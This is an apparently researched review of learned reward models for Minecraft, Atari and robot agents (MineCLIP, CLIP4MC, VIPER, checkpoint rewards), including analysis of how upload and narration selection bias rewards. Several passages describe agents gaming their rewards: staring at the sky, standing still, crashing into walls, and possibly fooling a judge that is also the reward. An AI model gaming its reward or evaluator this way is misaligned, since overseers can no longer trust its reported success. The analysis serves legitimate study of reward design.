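Both sheep tasks went poorly, but the reward may not be the main cause. When a single agent learned all twelve tasks by imitating successful episodes from the earlier training, success at shearing rose from 12.1% to 73.5% and at finding the portal from 37.4% to 99.1%, while success at hunting the cow fell from 83.5% to 46.8%. On one of two new tasks, hunting a pig, this agent succeeded in 1.3% of attempts at first and 46.0% after further training on the MineCLIP reward. An agent trained from scratch with the same reward and the same small amount of practice succeeded in 0%.

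Most of these tasks are ordinary chores, such as milking cows, shearing sheep, killing animals for food and digging holes, and few players would upload a video to show off digging a hole. These results therefore do not show that MineCLIP gives higher rewards for feats. The agents trained with MineCLIP did worst on the more exotic tasks, which were fighting a zombie pigman in the Nether and an enderman in the End. But agents trained with the hand-written reward also did badly on those, so the difficulty of the fights is enough to explain the poor results.

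The twelve tasks don't pair common and rare activities of similar difficulty. A proper test would need such pairs, so that researchers could check whether MineCLIP separates success from failure more clearly for the rare activities.

### Who judged the Creative tasks

For the four Creative tasks, Fan and colleagues counted an episode as a success if its average MineCLIP reward was above a threshold.

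MineDojo tested the judge on 100 successful and 100 failed episodes of each task, which people had put together. It grouped the 200 episodes' average scores into two clusters and set the threshold for success midway between the cluster centres. It then measured agreement with the human labels using the F1 score, which combines the share of passed episodes that were real successes with the share of real successes that passed. A perfect judge gets 100. The attention version of MineCLIP got 98.7 on the portal task, 100 on the ocean task, 99.4 on the hole task and 97.4 on the carpet task.

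Those numbers are excellent, but the attention version of MineCLIP both supplied these agents' only reward and judged whether they succeeded. The 97.6% for laying carpet is the share of episodes that got a high MineCLIP score after an agent had spent its whole training learning to get high MineCLIP scores. An agent that found some odd view of the floor that the model overrates would score just as well. The human check doesn't rule this out unless the labelled episodes include the tricks of fully trained agents, and the researchers don't say where the episodes came from. The comparison is also biased against the agents trained on the original CLIP, because they were judged by a model they had never trained on.

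Agreement was lower on harder tasks. For five of them, the researchers labelled 50 YouTube segments each and ran MineCLIP on these and on a set of negative examples:

| Task | MineCLIP (attention) | MineCLIP (averaging) | Original CLIP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ride a minecart | 95.9 | 96.9 | 70.0 |
| Build a fence | 91.4 | 83.1 | 24.5 |
| Build a swimming pool | 85.0 | 94.7 | 71.7 |
| Build a farm | 78.7 | 73.4 | 62.5 |
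| Build a house | 63.7 | 37.4 | 52.9 |

If there were as many negative examples as positive ones, a judge that accepted every clip would get an F1 of 66.7, which is higher than the 63.7 for "build a house". The gap between the house and the minecart makes sense, because a minecart ride is recognizable from any few seconds of it. Somebody building a house spends most of the time placing blocks, and a short clip of that could also show a barn or a wall being built. The clips also showed people playing, which is closer to MineCLIP's training data than an agent's play would be.

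Fan and colleagues call MineCLIP a proof of concept and say human judgement remains an important alternative, which seems right for anything that takes longer than a few seconds to recognise.

### CLIP4MC and the size of the cow

Jiang, Yue and colleagues (2023; published at a computer vision conference in 2024) found in *Reinforcement Learning Friendly Vision-Language Model for Minecraft* that MineCLIP gives a similarly high reward whenever the object named in the task is on the screen. An agent hunting a cow gets about the same reward for a distant cow as for one within reach of its sword, so it has little incentive to move closer.

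They blamed the data as well as the training method, and described the match between speech and screen in the YouTube collection as "totally a catastrophe". Their new dataset went through four cleaning steps:

1. **Transcripts.** They ran the audio through Whisper, a speech recognition program, because YouTube's automatic transcripts overlap and contain errors. Another program added punctuation, which gave them complete sentences.
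2. **Keywords.** They searched these sentences for names on MineDojo's list and also accepted plurals and compound forms.
3. **Scene changes.** They took 16 seconds of video around each sentence and split it into three parts where the content changed. They kept the part that MineCLIP scored as closest to the sentence.
4. **Correlation.** They ranked 1.28 million pairs by how large the named thing appears on the screen, then by MineCLIP's similarity score where no such thing was visible, and kept the top half.

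That left 640,000 pairs, the same number as in 2022. The cleaning probably removes many clips in which the narrator mentions something that isn't on screen, as in "my cow died yesterday". It can't add clips of players who milk a cow without speaking, because every pair still starts from a spoken name.

It also adds a bias toward close-ups. Because the researchers used MineCLIP to choose the clips, anything it recognised poorly was more likely to be left out. Nobody has measured how much that changed the mix of clips.

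The new model, CLIP4MC, also uses the target's size in the frame during training as a stand-in for progress, because a cow looks bigger as the player gets closer to it. To estimate size, the researchers modified MineCLIP to score small patches of each frame separately, then drew a box around the largest connected group of patches that matched the target's name.

They first tried giving less weight to clips with small targets, which didn't work because the model still learned to separate matching pairs from the rest. Their second attempt was to swap the correct clip for a random wrong one some of the time, with a probability that rises as the target shrinks:

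$$P_{\text{swap}}=0.5\cdot\max\left(0,\;1-\frac{\text{box area}}{0.02\cdot\text{frame area}}\right)$$

When a cow fills at least 2% of the frame, the pair stays as it is. The swap happens a quarter of the time when the cow fills 1%, and half the time when no cow is visible. The model therefore learns to give lower scores to distant cows. In a frame of 160 by 256 pixels, 2% is a patch of roughly 29 by 29 pixels, so this gradient in the scores matters mainly when the cow is far away.

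Jiang and colleagues tested three reward models on eight tasks: the official MineCLIP, a MineCLIP they retrained on the cleaned clips, and CLIP4MC. Like the 2022 agents, theirs also received a reward for true success, here 100 points. The table gives success rates in percent with the standard error over four runs.

| Task | CLIP4MC | MineCLIP, cleaned data | MineCLIP, official |
|---|---|---|---|
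| Milk a cow | 84.5 ± 2.0 | 84.4 ± 1.1 | 84.1 ± 0.5 |
| Shear wool | 74.6 ± 2.1 | 71.6 ± 3.5 | 73.2 ± 1.8 |
| Fight a spider | 85.8 ± 0.9 | 75.4 ± 10.1 | 82.7 ± 2.5 |
| Fight a zombie | 70.4 ± 8.3 | 63.6 ± 8.7 | 57.4 ± 3.7 |
| Hunt a cow | 39.8 ± 2.5 | 17.3 ± 10.6 | 11.6 ± 11.1 |
| Hunt a sheep | 45.9 ± 7.2 | 33.0 ± 18.1 | 28.5 ± 16.7 |
| Hunt a pig | 30.6 ± 8.4 | 14.1 ± 10.6 | 1.5 ± 0.6 |
| Hunt a chicken | 26.1 ± 3.5 | 15.3 ± 10.6 | 0.0 |

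The improvement is in the hunts, where the agent has to chase a fleeing animal and a reward that rises with closeness helps.

The effect of cleaning alone is less clear. It helped with the pig and the chicken, but the error ranges overlap heavily for the cow and the sheep. In a further test, agents used a model trained on 640,000 random clips from MineDojo's release. Halfway through training, they were much worse at shearing sheep than agents using the cleaned-data model (21.7% against 47.5%), but by the end they were about as good (68.5% against 71.6%). So on this task, cleaning mostly sped up learning.

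The researchers trained CLIP4MC and the retrained MineCLIP for 20 rounds and kept the versions that did best on the reinforcement learning tasks. They did not select the official MineCLIP this way, so some of the gap may be luck. They also report that CLIP4MC's reward tracks the size of the cow more closely than the official model's does, with a correlation of 0.81 against 0.62. This confirms that the training did what they intended, but the size estimates come from the same modified MineCLIP that they used to train CLIP4MC.

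The agent trained on the official MineCLIP to hunt a chicken learned to look at the sky, apparently because the sky scored well for a sentence about a chicken. Jiang and colleagues attribute this to mismatched clips in the YouTube data, which is plausible, though they didn't trace it to particular clips. The failure showed up in the true success test, with 0% of chickens killed. If this had been a Creative task with MineCLIP as the judge, the agent might well have passed.

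A target's size on screen doesn't measure progress in every task. In "dig a hole", the agent has nothing to approach, because the hole doesn't exist until the agent digs it. On that task, the CLIP4MC agent scored lower on MineCLIP's reward than an agent trained on that reward, but well above random play.

### DECKARD's new-maximum rule

Nottingham, Ammanabrolu and colleagues (2023), in *Do Embodied Agents Dream of Pixelated Sheep?*, dealt with staring in another way. Their agent, DECKARD, learns to craft Minecraft items one stage at a time, following recipes guessed by a language model. At each stage, such as collecting logs or cobblestone, it gets a MineCLIP reward on top of 1 point for obtaining the item:

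$$r=0.005\cdot\max(0,\;\bar{s}-21)$$

Here $\bar{s}$ is MineCLIP's raw matching score, averaged over 50 steps. Scores below 21 give no reward, which filters out the low scores that almost any screen would get. The agent is rewarded only when the score reaches a new maximum for the episode, so it gets nothing extra for looking at the same tree for a minute. The hand-written milking reward likewise counts only a new closest approach to the cow. Unlike DELTA, this rule doesn't subtract reward when the score drops, so an agent can walk around an obstacle without a penalty.

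An average MineCLIP score of 25 gives a reward of 0.02, so the agent would need fifty such rewards to equal the one for getting the item. MineCLIP guides the agent here, while success is determined from the game's inventory.

DECKARD learned to collect cobblestone, a dull activity that narrated videos might be expected to neglect. This doesn't show how good MineCLIP's signal for cobblestone is, because the agent started from a model already trained to imitate human gameplay videos, it also received the 1 point for collecting the real item, and the other agent that Nottingham and colleagues trained for comparison received the same MineCLIP reward.

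### Newer tests and replacements

Researchers still use MineCLIP. *FOUNDER* (2025), a study of agents for open-ended tasks, uses it with the DIRECT formula as a "strong baseline" for an agent that learns from a fixed set of recorded play.

A test from 2026 was much harsher. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *VLM-AR3L*, trained agents on four MineDojo tasks with MineCLIP as one of the rewards. Set beside the earlier studies, the success rates (in percent) for what is nominally the same reward model look like this:

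| Task | Fan and colleagues | Jiang and colleagues | Chen and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Milk a cow | 64.5 | 84.1 | 31 |
| Shear a sheep | 12.1 | 73.2 | 20 |
| Hunt a cow | 83.5 | 11.6 | 9 |
| Fight a spider | 80.5 | 82.7 | 11 |

The set-ups differ in many ways, including the length of training and the actions available to the agent. Chen and colleagues warn that their figures aren't directly comparable with the original because they left out self-imitation. That can't fully explain the difference in results, since Jiang and colleagues left it out too. A more likely cause is the success signal, which both earlier groups added and the 2026 agents seem to have lacked. The original CLIP beat MineCLIP on three of the four tasks this time, the reverse of the 2022 result. A success rate for "MineCLIP" is therefore hard to interpret without knowing how the rest of the training was done.

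Chen and colleagues also ran a test closer to the reward itself. They showed various models 100 pairs of pictures per task and had them pick the picture nearer to the goal. MineCLIP was right 39% to 56% of the time, where guessing gives 50%. Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash, a general-purpose model from late 2024, was right 76% to 82% of the time. The test is a little unfair to MineCLIP, which learned from video clips rather than single pictures, but the result agrees with the finding that MineCLIP detects a cow's presence better than its distance.

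In their own method, Gemini compares pairs of screenshots from the agent's play and picks the one closer to the goal. The researchers use these answers to train two small reward models. One scores a single screen, and the other judges whether the current screen is better than the one 16 steps earlier. The agent's reward is an equal mix of the two.

With it, agents succeeded in 95% of episodes on milking (38% with a hand-written dense reward), 70% on shearing (67%), 52% on hunting the cow (58%) and 85% on hunting the spider (99%). These results are for the best saved version of each agent over only 15 test episodes, so small differences aren't meaningful, but the increase on milking from MineCLIP's 31% to 95% is large.

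This method doesn't use Minecraft videos directly. Gemini may well have learned about the game from the same wikis, forums and videos, but outsiders can't search its training data for clips where someone said "chicken" while the video showed the sky.

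## When selection changes a reward and when it cancels out

The tests of MineCLIP showed what the model detects on the screen, but not how the players' choice of footage affected its scores. Part of that effect can be worked out without experiments. If a reward model learned perfectly from unlimited data, any distortion left in its reward would come from selection. The amount depends on the type of reward and on whether players select footage by what is on the screen or by what they say about it.

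### The score that InfoNCE aims for

MineCLIP's loss, InfoNCE, comes from van den Oord, Li and Vinyals (2018), in *Representation Learning with Contrastive Predictive Coding*, who trained models to predict upcoming stretches of speech, text and images. They also worked out which score makes the loss smallest. Take one text *l* and several clips. One clip occurred with the text, and the others come at random from the whole collection. Someone who knew all the probabilities would give clip *i* this chance of being the right one:

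$$P(i\text{ is right})=\frac{p(v_i\mid l)/p(v_i)}{\sum_j p(v_j\mid l)/p(v_j)}$$

The loss reaches its minimum when the model's own fraction equals this one, however many wrong clips there are. The best score is therefore

$$s^*(v,l)=\log\frac{p(v,l)}{p(v)\,p(l)}$$

This quantity is the pointwise mutual information of the clip and the text. It measures how much more often they occur together than they would by chance. If players say "milk a cow" in 1% of all clips but in 20% of the clips that look like this one, the score is log 20, or about 3.

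The loss doesn't fix the score completely. Li, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Approximation in Contrastive Representation Learning*, give the exact condition for a loss that picks the right text for a clip: the score must equal the formula above, times the temperature, plus any amount that depends on the clip alone. *Statistical Consistency and Generalization of Contrastive Representation Learning* (2026) shows that such a score still ranks the candidates correctly. MineCLIP's loss also picks the right clip for a text, which leaves only one constant undetermined. Uchiyama, Yanagi and colleagues (2025), in *CLIP-like Model as a Foundational Density Ratio Estimator*, read the scores of CLIP in the same way, as ratios of probabilities in both directions. *Contrastive Predictive Coding Done Right for Mutual Information Estimation* (2025) warns that the constant makes the raw scores unsuitable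 for measuring information. It does no harm to the reward, because it appears in every term when MineCLIP compares the task's text *G* with the other texts. If that comparison uses the training temperature, the result is

$$P_G(v)=\frac{p(v\mid G)}{\sum_l p(v\mid l)}$$

The reward does not depend on how often players say each text. If they say "diamond" a thousand times as often as "cobblestone", a perfect model gives diamonds no advantage as a result. The effect of filtering only by words, as in the search for item names, also cancels out.

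The optimal score comes from the literature. The effects of selection below are a new derivation from it, which holds only for unlimited data and a perfect model. All the rates in the example are invented.

### Feeding animals and fighting monsters

Suppose every clip is either quiet or dramatic and shows one of two activities, "feed the animals" or "fight a monster". The two activities are equally common. Feeding clips are quiet 90% of the time and fighting clips 30% of the time. Players upload 1% of quiet clips and 10% of dramatic ones.

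At first, assume that players always name the activity. Later, they will name it in only 1% of the quiet feeding clips and in 50% of all others. A million clips of play would then thin out like this:

| Clip | Played | Uploaded | Uploaded, with the activity named |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quiet feeding | 450,000 | 4,500 | 45 |
| Dramatic feeding | 50,000 | 5,000 | 2,500 |
| Quiet fighting | 150,000 | 1,500 | 750 |
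| Dramatic fighting | 350,000 | 35,000 | 17,500 |

We now train two reward models. The first is contrastive, like MineCLIP, and scores how well a clip matches "feed the animals" compared with "fight a monster", the only negative prompt. The second is a likelihood reward, simplified to score whole clips by how common they are in the footage instead of predicting the next frames.

| Reward | All play | Upload selection | Upload and narration selection |
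|---|---|---|---|
| Contrastive, quiet clip | 0.75 | 0.92 | 0.30 |
| Contrastive, dramatic clip | 0.125 | 0.35 | 0.51 |
| Likelihood, quiet clip | 0.60 | 0.13 | 0.13 |
| Likelihood, dramatic clip | 0.40 | 0.87 | 0.87 |

With all play available, the contrastive probability for a quiet clip is 0.9/(0.9 + 0.3) = 0.75. Among the uploads, 4,500 of the 9,500 feeding clips (47%) and 1,500 of the 36,500 fighting clips (4%) are quiet, which raises the probability to 0.474/(0.474 + 0.041) = 0.92. The quiet clip still scores higher than the dramatic one, so an agent trained on this reward still has an incentive to feed animals quietly.

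Selection changes the likelihood reward from 0.6 for quiet play and 0.4 for dramatic play to 0.13 and 0.87. An agent that maximizes this reward would learn to prefer dramatic play, although most play was quiet.

### Why the upload rate cancels in one reward and not the other

Write *u(v)* for the chance that players upload clip *v*. The uploaded footage then has the distribution

$$p'(v,l)=\frac{u(v)\,p(v,l)}{Z}$$

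where *Z* makes the probabilities add up to 1. The likelihood reward becomes

$$\log p'(v)=\log p(v)+\log u(v)-\log Z$$

so the whole upload rate goes into the reward. In the example, quiet clips are only 1.5 times as common as dramatic ones, and any upload rate that favours drama by more than 1.5 to 1 reverses the order. Conditioning on the task would not have saved it: among feeding clips alone, the split moves from 90% quiet to 47%.

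The contrastive score divides by *p'(v)*, which contains the same upload rate, and *u(v)* cancels:

$$s'(v,l)=\log\frac{p(l\mid v)}{p'(l)}=s^*(v,l)+\log\frac{p(l)}{p'(l)}$$

The remaining shift depends only on the text. With two texts, it multiplies the odds of "feed the animals" by the same number for every clip, so it can't change which clip comes first. Here the number is 36,500/9,500, or 3.84, which raises the odds from 3 to 11.5 for a quiet clip and from 0.14 to 0.55 for a dramatic one.

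Although the uploads are full of fights, the probability of feeding rises for both kinds of clip, and a dramatic clip's probability of "fight a monster" falls from 0.875 to 0.65. Narration about fighting is now common, so a dramatic scene is weaker evidence for it. An abundance of feats on YouTube wouldn't by itself make a perfect contrastive model overrate them.

Uchiyama and colleagues define covariate shift as a change in how often different inputs appear, while the outputs that go with each input stay the same. Upload selection is an example, with clips as inputs and commentary as outputs. *Classifier Technology and the Illusion of Progress* gives a medical example in which a rule built in one clinic for classifying patients also applies in another, as long as the clinics differ only in the distribution of the measurements the rule uses and the model can represent the true relationship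 between those measurements and the patient's class.

Selection cancels out only if players choose uploads based solely on what is on the screen. If they upload a clip for a good joke, the upload rate also depends on the text of the commentary, and the argument about narration selection applies instead.

### What narration selection does

Write *n(v, l)* for the chance that a player doing activity *l* in clip *v* names it. With two texts, the odds now change by a factor that differs from clip to clip:

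$$\frac{P_G(v)}{1-P_G(v)}=c\cdot\frac{n(v,G)}{n(v,N)}\cdot\frac{p(G\mid v)}{p(N\mid v)}$$

Here *N* is the wrong answer and *c* is the same for all clips. The ratio of naming rates is 0.5/0.5 = 1 for dramatic clips and 0.01/0.5 = 0.02 for quiet clips. The low ratio for quiet clips turns a strong sign of feeding into a sign of fighting, because the few quiet clips in which anyone names the activity are mostly fights. The order reverses, with 0.30 for quiet clips and 0.51 for dramatic clips.

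Upload selection isn't needed for this. If players published everything but talked in the same way, the probabilities would be 0.34 and 0.55. But quiet feeding is 21 times stronger evidence of feeding than dramatic feeding is, so the order survives unless players name quiet feeding less than 1/21 as often as the other activities, or in under 2.4% of clips. The order also survives if players talk less whenever things are quiet, whichever of the two activities they are doing, because the lower rate appears in both the numerator and the denominator and cancels.

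A likelihood reward that ignores speech doesn't change at all, provided that its footage includes the silent videos.

Fan and colleagues did not publish how often players name what they are doing, so whether any real task crosses such a threshold is unknown. Evidence from other datasets suggests that the problem is common. *On the Value of Cross-Modal Misalignment in Multimodal Representation Learning* (Cai, Liu and colleagues, 2025) cites a large collection of videos in which more than half of the supposedly matching clips and captions did not match. It also proves that, under the paper's assumptions, if captions always leave out the same feature, such as an object's texture, the best model's representation doesn't depend on that feature. The proof uses a simplified stand-in for the contrastive loss.

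The optimal score implies something similar for MineCLIP. If players say the same things whether a cow is near or far, *p(l | v)* is the same in both cases, and a perfect model gives them the same score. That fits what Jiang and colleagues measured. It would also explain why their fix had to change the training pairs, since players had never mentioned the distance.

More footage doesn't help with this type of gap, since players go on leaving out the same things. Kamath, Hessel and colleagues (2026), in *Scale Can't Overcome Pragmatics*, studied it in captioned pictures. People caption a photo "at the game today!" rather than counting the 37 people in it. The researchers searched about two billion captions for words of position such as "right of", then checked samples by hand, because a phrase like "right of way" also matches. They estimated that about 0.1% of captions described a position,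 while the word "black" alone occurred in 3.2%.

On tests of position, counting, negation and time order, open models scored 54 points below people on average. Extra data, larger models and captions translated from other languages did not close the gap. Better instructions to caption writers did help, and some drew out two to three times as many mentions of number and position for the same pictures. This evidence comes from pictures rather than gameplay, and part of the problem is that such words are rare, which would not matter to a perfect model. But the remedy should carry over to gameplay, where a researcher could pay players to narrate the dull parts.

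### Three or more texts, and the threshold

Upload selection can reverse the order when the task has more than one wrong answer. Suppose the texts are "feed the animals", "chop down a tree" and "fight a monster", and that these activities are quiet 60%, 90% and 10% of the time. With all play available, the probability of feeding is 0.375 for a quiet clip and 0.29 for a dramatic one. With the same upload rates as before, it is 0.21 for the quiet clip and 0.36 for the dramatic one.

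The shift is still one number per text, but it now differs between the two wrong answers. Few tree-chopping clips reach YouTube, so each quiet clip becomes stronger evidence for "chop down a tree", and that text's weight relative to feeding rises by a factor of 2.4. The weight of "fight a monster" falls by half. The reward for feeding therefore drops in quiet clips, where its main competitor is tree-chopping, and rises in dramatic clips, where its main competitor is fighting.

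The reversal requires fairly unusual numbers. If feeding and fighting had kept their original rates of 90% and 30%, tree-chopping would have to be quiet about 99% of the time for the reversal to occur. Still, the guarantee for two texts doesn't cover MineCLIP, which scored "shear a sheep" against several other texts.

Even when selection preserves the order of clips, it can eliminate the reward, because the DIRECT formula gives reward only for probability above chance. For example, an unusual clip, too rare to affect the totals, might show a half-hearted fight with a fair probability of 0.7 for "fight a monster". With two texts, chance is 0.5 and the reward is 0.2. Upload selection divides the odds by 3.84, which lowers the probability to 0.38 and the reward to zero. The clip still ranks above any clip with a lower fair probability, but those clips also get zero reward, so an agent can't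 learn from the ranking.

In the main example, narration selection leaves the quiet feeding clip with a reward of zero and the dramatic one with 0.006, which would give an agent almost no signal to learn from. The DELTA formula, which rewards changes in probability, has no floor at zero, but it would penalize the agent by about 0.2 for moving from a dramatic feeding scene to a quiet one.

### With limited data and an imperfect model

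The upload rate cancels out if the model has learned *p(l | v)* correctly for every clip, however rare. In the table above, only 45 of the 450,000 quiet feeding clips are usable. If players had produced 10,000 clips instead of a million, the expected number of usable ones would be 0.45, and most such datasets would contain none.

*Dynamic Cluster Data Sampling for Efficient and Long-Tail-Aware Vision-Language Pre-training* (2026) reports a log-linear relation between how often a thing appears in image captions and how well a CLIP-type model recognises it without further training, so each tenfold increase in frequency raises accuracy by roughly the same amount. The fit isn't perfect, since some common things also scored badly. If gameplay follows the same pattern, uploading quiet scenes a tenth as often would lower the model's accuracy on them by one such step.

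Rare combinations are a problem too. *Impact of Pretraining Word Co-occurrence on Compositional Generalization in Multimodal Models* (2025) tested CLIP on artificial pictures showing an object with at least one other thing. Accuracy on the object correlated at 0.99 with how strongly the things in the picture were associated in the training data, with an accuracy gap of 18%. A model that has learned to recognize cows from dramatic videos may therefore still misidentify a cow in a scene that players seldom publish.

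Showing the model rare examples more often during training helps it learn them. The sampling method in *Dynamic Cluster Data Sampling* did this and beat ordinary training on rare things with half as many training examples, while doing almost as well on common ones. For gameplay, this method would also select by clip, so it would not change the order for a perfect model with two texts, but it would improve a real model's estimates. Resampling can't replace footage that players never uploaded.

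A model's limited size can also make the reward depend on the upload rate again. Li and colleagues show that a model like MineCLIP, which compares vectors of limited length, can reproduce a full table of ideal scores for every clip and text only if the table is simple enough. Otherwise the best approximation keeps the strongest patterns and drops the rest. Their measure of error weights each clip by its frequency in the data. Quiet clips are 60% of play in the example but 13% of uploads, so if a model has to drop something, getting them wrong would add little to its error.

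Some play never reaches YouTube. *Factorizable Joint Shift in Multinomial Classification* (2022), which covers selection that may depend on both the input and its label, assumes that every case has some chance of selection. The jerky play of an untrained agent may break that assumption. If a clip's upload rate is zero, its ideal score is zero divided by zero, and the agent's reward is whatever the network happens to output.

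## Rewards that follow a recorded playthrough

MineCLIP depends on what players say over their footage. Other methods don't use the commentary and reward the agent for following a recording of somebody playing. A video doesn't show which buttons the player pressed, so OpenAI's VPT, which trains Minecraft agents to imitate players, uses a separate model to predict them. Methods that use the video only as a reward don't need the player's button presses, because the agent finds its own by trial and error.

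An agent rewarded for following a player may also copy the player's wrong turns and miss better routes. How much this happens depends a lot on the reward formula.

### Checkpoints along a YouTube video

In *Playing hard exploration games by watching YouTube*, Aytar, Pfaff and colleagues at DeepMind (2018) trained agents on Montezuma's Revenge, Pitfall! and Private Eye, three Atari games where points are hard to earn. The first points in Montezuma's Revenge are about 100 steps away, and an ordinary reinforcement learner never reached them.

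For each game they trained on three YouTube videos and kept one for testing. The videos differed from the agent's version of the game in size, shape and colour, and some had text or avatars on top. Comparing pixels would therefore have been hopeless. Instead, they trained a neural network to turn each screen into a vector of 1,024 numbers, so that the same moment in different videos would get similar vectors. Nobody labelled anything. The network learned from two exercises:

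- **Time.** Given two frames from one video, it predicted how far apart they were: 0, 1, 2, 3–4, 5–20 or 21–200 frames.
- **Sound.** Given a frame and a snippet of the soundtrack, it predicted the gap in the same way. Atari games make a noise when the player jumps or picks something up, so this drew the network's attention to those events.

To check the result, a frame in one video was matched to its closest frame in a second video, and that second frame was then matched back to its closest frame in the first. The second match landed within one frame of the starting point for 44.2% of frames, compared with 30.5% when using raw pixels. Most frames failed, but the test is stricter than the reward requires.

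The researchers then placed a checkpoint every 16 frames along one video, which is roughly one per second. The agent's reward was

$$r=0.5\cdot\mathbb{1}(a\cdot c>0.5)$$

where *a* is the vector for the agent's screen and *c* the vector for the checkpoint, both centred and scaled to length 1, so that a perfect match gives a product of 1. The agent gets half a point when the product is above 0.5 and nothing otherwise. Only the next two checkpoints count at any moment. The agent can skip one, but it can't jump ahead.

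The table shows average scores over 200 episodes for the best agent in each game. DQfD, an earlier agent, learned from expert play that included the button presses and rewards.

| Game | Average human | DQfD | Checkpoints only | Checkpoints and game score | Scores in the chosen videos |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Montezuma's Revenge | 4,743 | 4,660 | 37,233 | 58,175 | 6,100 to 242,900 |
| Pitfall! | 6,464 | 57 | 54,912 | 76,813 | 27,334 to 114,000 |
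| Private Eye | 69,571 | 42,457 | 98,213 | 98,763 | 101,500 to 101,800 |

The agents beat the average human in all three games without receiving the games' own points as reward. Adding those points to the reward raised the score by 56% in Montezuma's Revenge and 40% in Pitfall!, but by less than 1% in Private Eye.

In all thirteen videos, the player did better than the average human, often many times better (last column). The human average comes from earlier research and may have been measured under different conditions, but that is unlikely to explain such a wide gap. Aytar and colleagues say they picked the videos for their differences in appearance. Strong players may be more likely to upload videos, or the researchers may have preferred good runs, but we can't tell which from the scores. The selection was useful because a recording of an average player would have led the agent to an average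 score.

It is less clear whether the agents beat the player they followed. In Private Eye they did not, since they scored lower than the player in every video. In the other two games, their scores fall within the range of the videos' scores.

These results are old. Go-Explore, a later method that returns to promising states and explores from them, does very well on Montezuma's Revenge without a player's recording. But the checkpoint reward is still the clearest case of an agent following one player's route.

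### Shortcuts and wrong turns

Suppose a five-minute recording has 280 checkpoints, each worth half a point before discounting. The agent has collected the first 100 when it discovers a passage that skips the next 50. If it takes the passage, it arrives at the scene of checkpoint 151, but only checkpoints 101 and 102 count at that stage. It loses the 25 points for the part it skipped and the 65 points for everything afterwards, unless a later screen happens to resemble checkpoint 101 or 102. An agent trained on this reward alone therefore has an incentive to avoid the shortcut.

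If the recorded player walks into a dead end and back out, the agent has to go in as well, because it can skip only one checkpoint at a time. The agent loses little by wandering off on its own, since the next checkpoint is still there when it comes back.

An agent can also miss rewards by doing things in a safer order than the recorded player did. If the player fetched the sword before the key, an agent that goes for the key first earns nothing for it. The agent's later screens may also fail to match the recording, because the player's inventory is among the things the network responds to most strongly.

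All this follows from the formula, and Aytar and colleagues did not test a shortcut. Their observations are consistent with the formula, as the agent learned to time its jumps over enemies better "while still following the expert's trajectory". They also trained agents on three different recordings of Montezuma's Revenge. All three cleared the first level but their scores differed, though some of the difference may be ordinary variation between training runs.

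Salimans and Chen (2018), in *Learning Montezuma's Revenge from a Single Demonstration*, used a recording without rewarding the agent for matching it. They recorded a 71,500-point run with a tool that let them rewind the game and correct mistakes. The agent started near the end of the run and trained on the game's score. Once at least 20% of its attempts equalled the recorded player's score from that point on, the researchers moved the start a little earlier, repeating this until the agent started at the beginning.

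The final agent scored 74,500. Much of its play mirrored the recording, but it collected more diamonds. It also left the route at one point because a key it had already taken reappeared after a while, which Salimans and Chen had not known would happen. So the recording got the agent through the hard exploration, and rewarding it for the game score led it to do better than the recording.

The victory is modest. Salimans and Chen call themselves novices, expert players score more than ten times as much, and the result comes from a single training run that took 128 graphics processors two weeks. The agent also depended heavily on precise play. When the researchers made the game repeat the previous action a quarter of the time, its average score fell to 10,000. The method worked much less well on Pitfall!

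This approach is easier to apply to racing games, because the track already fixes most of the route. TMRL, a system for training agents on the racing game Trackmania, uses a single human run as its reference trajectory, according to Hall of Dreams' *Trackmania I*. The Drive's *This AI-Driven Trackmania Bot Can't Be Beat* describes a hobby project, not a controlled experiment, in which a YouTuber, Yosh, first had his bot shadow his personal best and then kept training it until he could no longer beat it. The bot also learned to smash into walls when that earned points quickly.

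### Rewards from video prediction

Escontrela, Adeniji and colleagues (2023), in *Video Prediction Models as Rewards for Reinforcement Learning*, call their method VIPER. They train a model to predict the next frame of a video, then reward the agent when its own next frame is one that the model considers likely:

$$r_t=\ln p_\theta(x_{t+1}\mid x_{t-k},\ldots,x_t)+\beta\,r_t^{\text{expl}}$$

Here *x* is a frame and *k* is the number of earlier frames the model uses. If the model gave the frame that actually followed a probability of 0.5, the first term would be −0.7; at 0.01 it would be −4.6. Real values are far lower because the model predicts each frame as a grid of small codes. This is a likelihood reward, so any selection in which playthroughs people upload affects it directly, as the previous section explained.

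The second term rewards exploration. Without it, the agent would look for the single most likely sequence of frames, which can be quite unlike normal play. Escontrela and colleagues compare this to a coin that lands heads 60% of the time. The most likely sequence of 1,000 flips is all heads, but a typical sequence has about 600. To match the recordings, the agent has to keep its play varied as well as likely. In one version, the exploration reward is larger where ten small prediction models disagree about what happens next. On simulated control tasks, the agent's behaviour collapsed when the term's weight, β, was set to 0, and raising β improved the results.

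VIPER was tested on 28 tasks, seven of them Atari games, with no reward from the tasks. On Atari it came close to an agent trained on the real score. For the Atari footage, the researchers trained agents on the real score, let each play 1,000 episodes, and kept the best 100. None of VIPER's footage shows a human player.

That filter caused a failure in Pong. The opponent never scores in the best episodes, so the model had only seen a scoreboard with a zero on the opponent's side. As soon as the opponent scored against the learning agent, the agent's play became erratic. Covering the scoreboard during the model's training made the agents more stable.

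This is a measured example of how a reward based only on good play becomes unreliable when the game goes badly. Covering the scoreboard worked because the problem was confined to one corner of the screen. When a Minecraft player is starving in the dark with no tools, the whole screen looks different, so covering part of it would not fix the reward.

VIPER also rewarded agents for standing still on the robot-arm tasks, because neighbouring frames were so similar that the model gave high likelihoods to a motionless arm. The agents rarely moved. Using only every fourth frame fixed this. The same problem is likely with gameplay videos, which also have plenty of still moments, such as menus and crafting screens. Escontrela and colleagues add that where the footage is unpredictable, the agent may prefer the situations that are easiest for the model to predict.

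An agent that leaves the recorded route does better with VIPER than with checkpoints. It loses reward while its screen looks unfamiliar, but the model uses at most the last 16 frames, so the reward recovers once the agent is back in familiar territory. An agent that takes a shortcut the recorded players never took therefore loses some reward, but not the reward for the rest of the game.

### Progress measured in time

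Liu, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *TimeRewarder*, avoid predicting whole frames, which they criticise in VIPER for its computing cost and for reward hacking. Their work first appeared in 2025. Their model takes two frames from one recording and predicts how far apart they are, as a share of the recording's length:

$$d_{uv}=\frac{v-u}{T-1}$$

where *u* and *v* are the positions of the frames and *T* is the number of frames. The value is 1 from the first frame to the last and −1 from the last to the first. Training uses frame pairs in both orders, so the model also learns what going backwards looks like. Short gaps come up more often than long ones, because the agent's reward at each step is the predicted distance between two neighbouring frames.

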